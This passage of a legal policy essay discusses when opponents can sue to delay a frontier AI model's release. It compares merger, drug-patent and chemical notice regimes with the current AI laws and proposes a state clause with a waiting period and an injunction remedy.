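Opponents of a chemical can still run out of time. If the EPA finds that a chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can start making it immediately, even before the EPA publishes the finding. Suits against the EPA's orders can also be slow. In August 2022 the EPA authorized Chevron to make new chemicals for use in fuels. National Law Review's *NGO Seeks Review of TSCA Section 5 Order for New Chemical Substance* reports that a community group in Pascagoula, Mississippi, sued the following April. In September 2024, two years after the authorization, the EPA (2024) told the court that the group had sued too late.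 The EPA also said that it had found "potential infirmities" in the order and wanted to reconsider it.

### What the AI laws contain

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report on a new frontier model before or at the time of release, so the report may give no advance notice. The law also requires the developer to follow its own published safety framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But only the attorney general can seek that penalty, and only after a violation. A private plaintiff might seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, but would need to have lost money and to learn of the violation before release.

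New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

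Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker announced that he would sign it. According to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026), it is the first American law to require independent audits of whether frontier developers keep their own safety commitments. The audits would give a court better evidence than a company's description of itself. But they cover a developer's practices and do not by themselves hold back the release of any particular model.

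The European Union's AI Act requires the earliest notice. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This notice can come months before release. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test such models, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one, all without going to court first. But the developer can release the model without waiting for the Commission's answer, and outsiders have no right to see the notice.

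President Trump signed an order on June 2, 2026, that, according to Faegre Drinker, allows but does not require developers to let the government examine their models before release. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter bill that would forbid a developer to deploy an advanced model unless it took part in a Department of Energy testing program.

| Law | Notice | Wait | Who can act |
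|---|---|---|---|
| Hart-Scott-Rodino (mergers) | To two agencies, in confidence | Usually 30 days, longer if an agency wants more documents | Federal agencies, states, some private parties |
| Hatch-Waxman (drugs) | To the patent holder | Up to 30 months after a prompt suit | The patent holder |
| Toxic Substances Control Act | To the EPA, partly public | At least until the EPA decides | The EPA; others can challenge its orders |
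| SB 53 (California) | Public, but possibly on release day | None | Attorney general, for penalties |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Similar to SB 53 | None | Attorney general, for penalties |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Outside audit of safety practices | None reported | No private right reported |
| AI Act (European Union) | To the Commission, possibly during training | None | The Commission |
| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary | None | No one, since taking part is optional |

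### What a license would change

Congress could instead require a license for each release. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) discuss licensing systems modeled on those for aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. They conclude that an agency would need new legislation to run one, and they worry that ordinary administrative procedure is too slow for AI.

A decision to grant a license would be final agency action, so the Abbott Laboratories test would apply directly. Opponents could argue that the agency had ignored a failed safety test and, as in the engineered-bacteria case, would not have to prove the danger itself.

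They could not necessarily sue as soon as the developer applied, as Pfizer learned when it tried to keep a competitor to its heart drug Procardia XL off the market. Procardia XL releases its active ingredient through a patented pump inside the tablet. Mylan, a generic manufacturer, asked the FDA to approve a version with a different release mechanism. When the FDA accepted the application for review, Pfizer sued the agency, arguing that the difference disqualified Mylan's drug from the simpler procedure for generics.

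In *Pfizer Inc. v. Shalala* (1999), Judge Douglas Ginsburg held for the D.C. Circuit that Pfizer's suit was unripe because the FDA might never approve Mylan's drug. The FDA tentatively approved the drug while the case was pending, but he still found the suit premature. Pfizer's separate patent infringement suit against Mylan blocked final approval until at least December 1999, so "nothing untoward" could happen to Pfizer before then.

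Pfizer therefore had two lawsuits over the same application, and only the suit against the FDA was premature. Congress had made filing the application an act of patent infringement, but it had not created a similar way to challenge the FDA's review early.

An early suit against an agency can succeed if the question is purely legal and the date is known. Teva, another generic manufacturer, expected six months without generic competition when its blood-pressure drugs went on sale on April 6, 2010. The FDA had ruled in two earlier cases that companies in Teva's position forfeited that period. In *Teva Pharmaceuticals USA, Inc. v. Sebelius* (2010), a D.C. Circuit majority held the case ripe although the FDA had given Teva only tentative approval. More facts would not have helped the court interpret the statute, and there was virtually no doubt what the FDA would do. The court ruled for Teva on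 March 2, five weeks before the sale date. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought *Pfizer* required dismissal.

If these cases applied to AI licenses, opponents could perhaps bring an early challenge to a legal policy, such as an agency's practice of accepting developers' own tests. But they would have to wait for final approval to argue that a particular model's safeguards were too weak, and the developer might be ready to publish the weights that same day. A licensing law would therefore also need a delay between approval and release.

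If a license took effect immediately, opponents of an open-weight model could cite a remark in *Pfizer Inc. v. Shalala*. Ginsburg wrote that the case might have been ripe if the FDA's acceptance of the application had somehow ended Pfizer's chance of ever getting meaningful review. An immediate license could end that chance for the model's opponents. But the remark did not decide the case, and a legislature could settle the matter by stating in one sentence when a license takes effect.

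### A model clause

A state could create a moment to sue without setting up a licensing agency. SB 53 already penalizes a developer that does not follow its own safety framework, so a short addition could supply the notice, the wait and the plaintiff:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, or starting internal use other than testing, a developer must notify the attorney general. The notice must include the model's safety-test results and list the safeguards that the developer's framework requires.
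2. The attorney general must publish a summary within two working days.
3. The developer must wait 15 days after publication. If someone sues in that time, it must wait until a judge rules on a preliminary injunction, but no more than 45 days from publication. The judge may extend this limit once, by up to 21 days.
4. Filing a notice for a model that lacks the required safeguards is a violation, and a court must presume that releasing or using the model without them would cause irreparable harm.
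5. The attorney general may sue, and so may anyone whom the model's dangerous abilities specifically threaten. The only remedy is an injunction.

The fourth part borrows the artificial infringement from drug-patent law, and the waiting period comes from merger law. As with mergers, the absence of a suit during the waiting period would not count as approval, and a plaintiff could still sue later under other laws.

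Suppose a company called Larkspur has finished a model, L-5, that can break into hospital computer systems. Larkspur's framework requires outside testers to spend two weeks trying to get past the safeguards of any such model, but the testers of L-5 had four days.

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 25 | Larkspur files its notice, with the four-day test report |
| March 1 | The attorney general publishes a summary |
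| March 12 | A hospital network sues |
| March 16 | The 15 days end; without a suit, Larkspur could release L-5 the next day |
| March 19 | Larkspur gives the full report to the hospitals' lawyers and experts |
| April 5 | The judge holds a hearing |
| April 15 | The 45 days end, unless the judge has extended them |

On March 12 the judge has a finished model, a written promise, a test report and a date after which waiting may do permanent damage. She only has to decide whether four days of testing satisfy a promise of two weeks, not predict whether L-5 will hurt anybody. If they don't, she can forbid release until the testers finish, which might take ten more days. This narrow question is much more like the stapler contract dispute, which a judge resolved in about a month, than the dispute over the Navy's sonar.

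Larkspur could avoid all this by weakening its framework in February. The clause should therefore hold a developer to the framework in force when training began, although a company could still write a vague one before training starts. The clause should also require a new notice if Larkspur retrains L-5 after filing. Otherwise, the company could submit a cautious version of the model and release a different one.

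For the presumption of irreparable harm to replace the ordinary test for preliminary injunctions in federal court, Congress would have to say so clearly. The Supreme Court applied that test in *Starbucks v. McKinney*.

### Rivals, delay and secrecy

Pfizer brought its suits to hold off a competitor, and AI developers would be tempted to do the same. A limit from merger law would help. In *Cargill v. Monfort* (1986), a beef packer tried to stop two competitors from merging. The Supreme Court held that a private plaintiff must face the kind of injury the antitrust laws exist to prevent, and that profits lost to tougher competition do not qualify. The model clause similarly requires a threat from the AI model's dangerous abilities, so xAI could not use it merely because L-5 might win its customers. A rival could still pay a hospital's legal bills, and a judge should probably make the plaintiff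 disclose that.

Delay is a more serious drawback. A 45-day wait would have been longer than the interval between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Such a wait would also delay useful models for the people who defend hospital networks. But most notices might pass without a suit. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal court in Texas observed in February 2026 that 92% of reported mergers prompt no investigation or further request. Plaintiffs can prolong a wait, as they did in drug-patent suits. Brand-name companies obtained one 30-month stay after another until the FDA (2003) limited them to one per application. To prevent this, the model clause allows only one extension.

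The Texas court struck down a longer merger form partly because the FTC could not identify one illegal merger in 46 years that the form would have prevented. An AI agency's notice rule could fail for the same reason, since the agency would have at least as much trouble naming a catastrophe that the notice would have stopped. Legislators could reduce that risk by listing the contents of the notice in the statute instead of leaving them to the agency.

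Confidential notices work for mergers because the agencies that receive them are also the likely plaintiffs, but a hospital can't sue over a notice it has never seen. Full publication would be worse, since the test results might show how to get past the safeguards. The model clause therefore makes only a summary public and lets the lawyers and experts see the rest under a court order.

### Free speech

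Developers would probably call any compulsory wait a restraint on speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which instruct a machine and do not express ideas to people. No Supreme Court decision settles this. Mark and Scher argue that even if judges did treat release as speech, a licensing system could survive with clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

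The model clause involves a judge and sets deadlines from the start, but it ends in an injunction, and courts are most suspicious of orders that forbid speech in advance. To stop a newspaper from publishing classified documents, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A developer would therefore have a stronger case against the injunction than against the notice.

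The plaintiff could reply that the order concerns what L-5 can do to a hospital's computers, not any opinions it might express. Mark and Scher cite several decisions upholding rules aimed at what software does. They expect judges to find a danger such as AI-assisted biological weapons more concrete than a loss of control over AI. They also describe a 1979 case in which a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing a supposed recipe for a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. An injunction against one developer would similarly lose its value if someone leaked the weights.

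### How far Congress can go

Congress can create a waiting period, but it cannot give everyone in the country standing to enforce it in federal court. In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff needs a concrete injury even when a statute authorizes the suit. Two environmental groups brought a citizen suit under the Toxic Substances Control Act, accusing the EPA of failing to act on toxic chemicals that form in plastic containers (ELR, *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Zeldin*, 2026). In May 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case because they lacked standing (Bloomberg Law, *Groups Lack Standing in PFAS-from-Plastics Case, DC Circuit Says*, 2026).

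Congress has more power to authorize early suits when it creates a procedure to protect people who already have something at stake. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), Justice Scalia wrote for the Supreme Court that Congress could not let just anyone sue to make the government follow the law. But he said that someone who lives beside the site of a proposed dam can sue if the government skips the required environmental study, even though the study might not stop the dam and the builders might not finish it for years. In such cases the Court relaxes its usual requirement that the injury be immediate.

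A hospital network that uses the kind of software L-5 can break into could argue that it faces a particular risk, like someone who lives beside the dam. Someone who fears that AI will end humanity could not easily argue this, because everyone shares that risk. The practical option for that person is a suit by a state attorney general in state court. California would be the most useful state to start with, because it already has SB 53 and four of the five companies that the nonprofits sued have their headquarters there.
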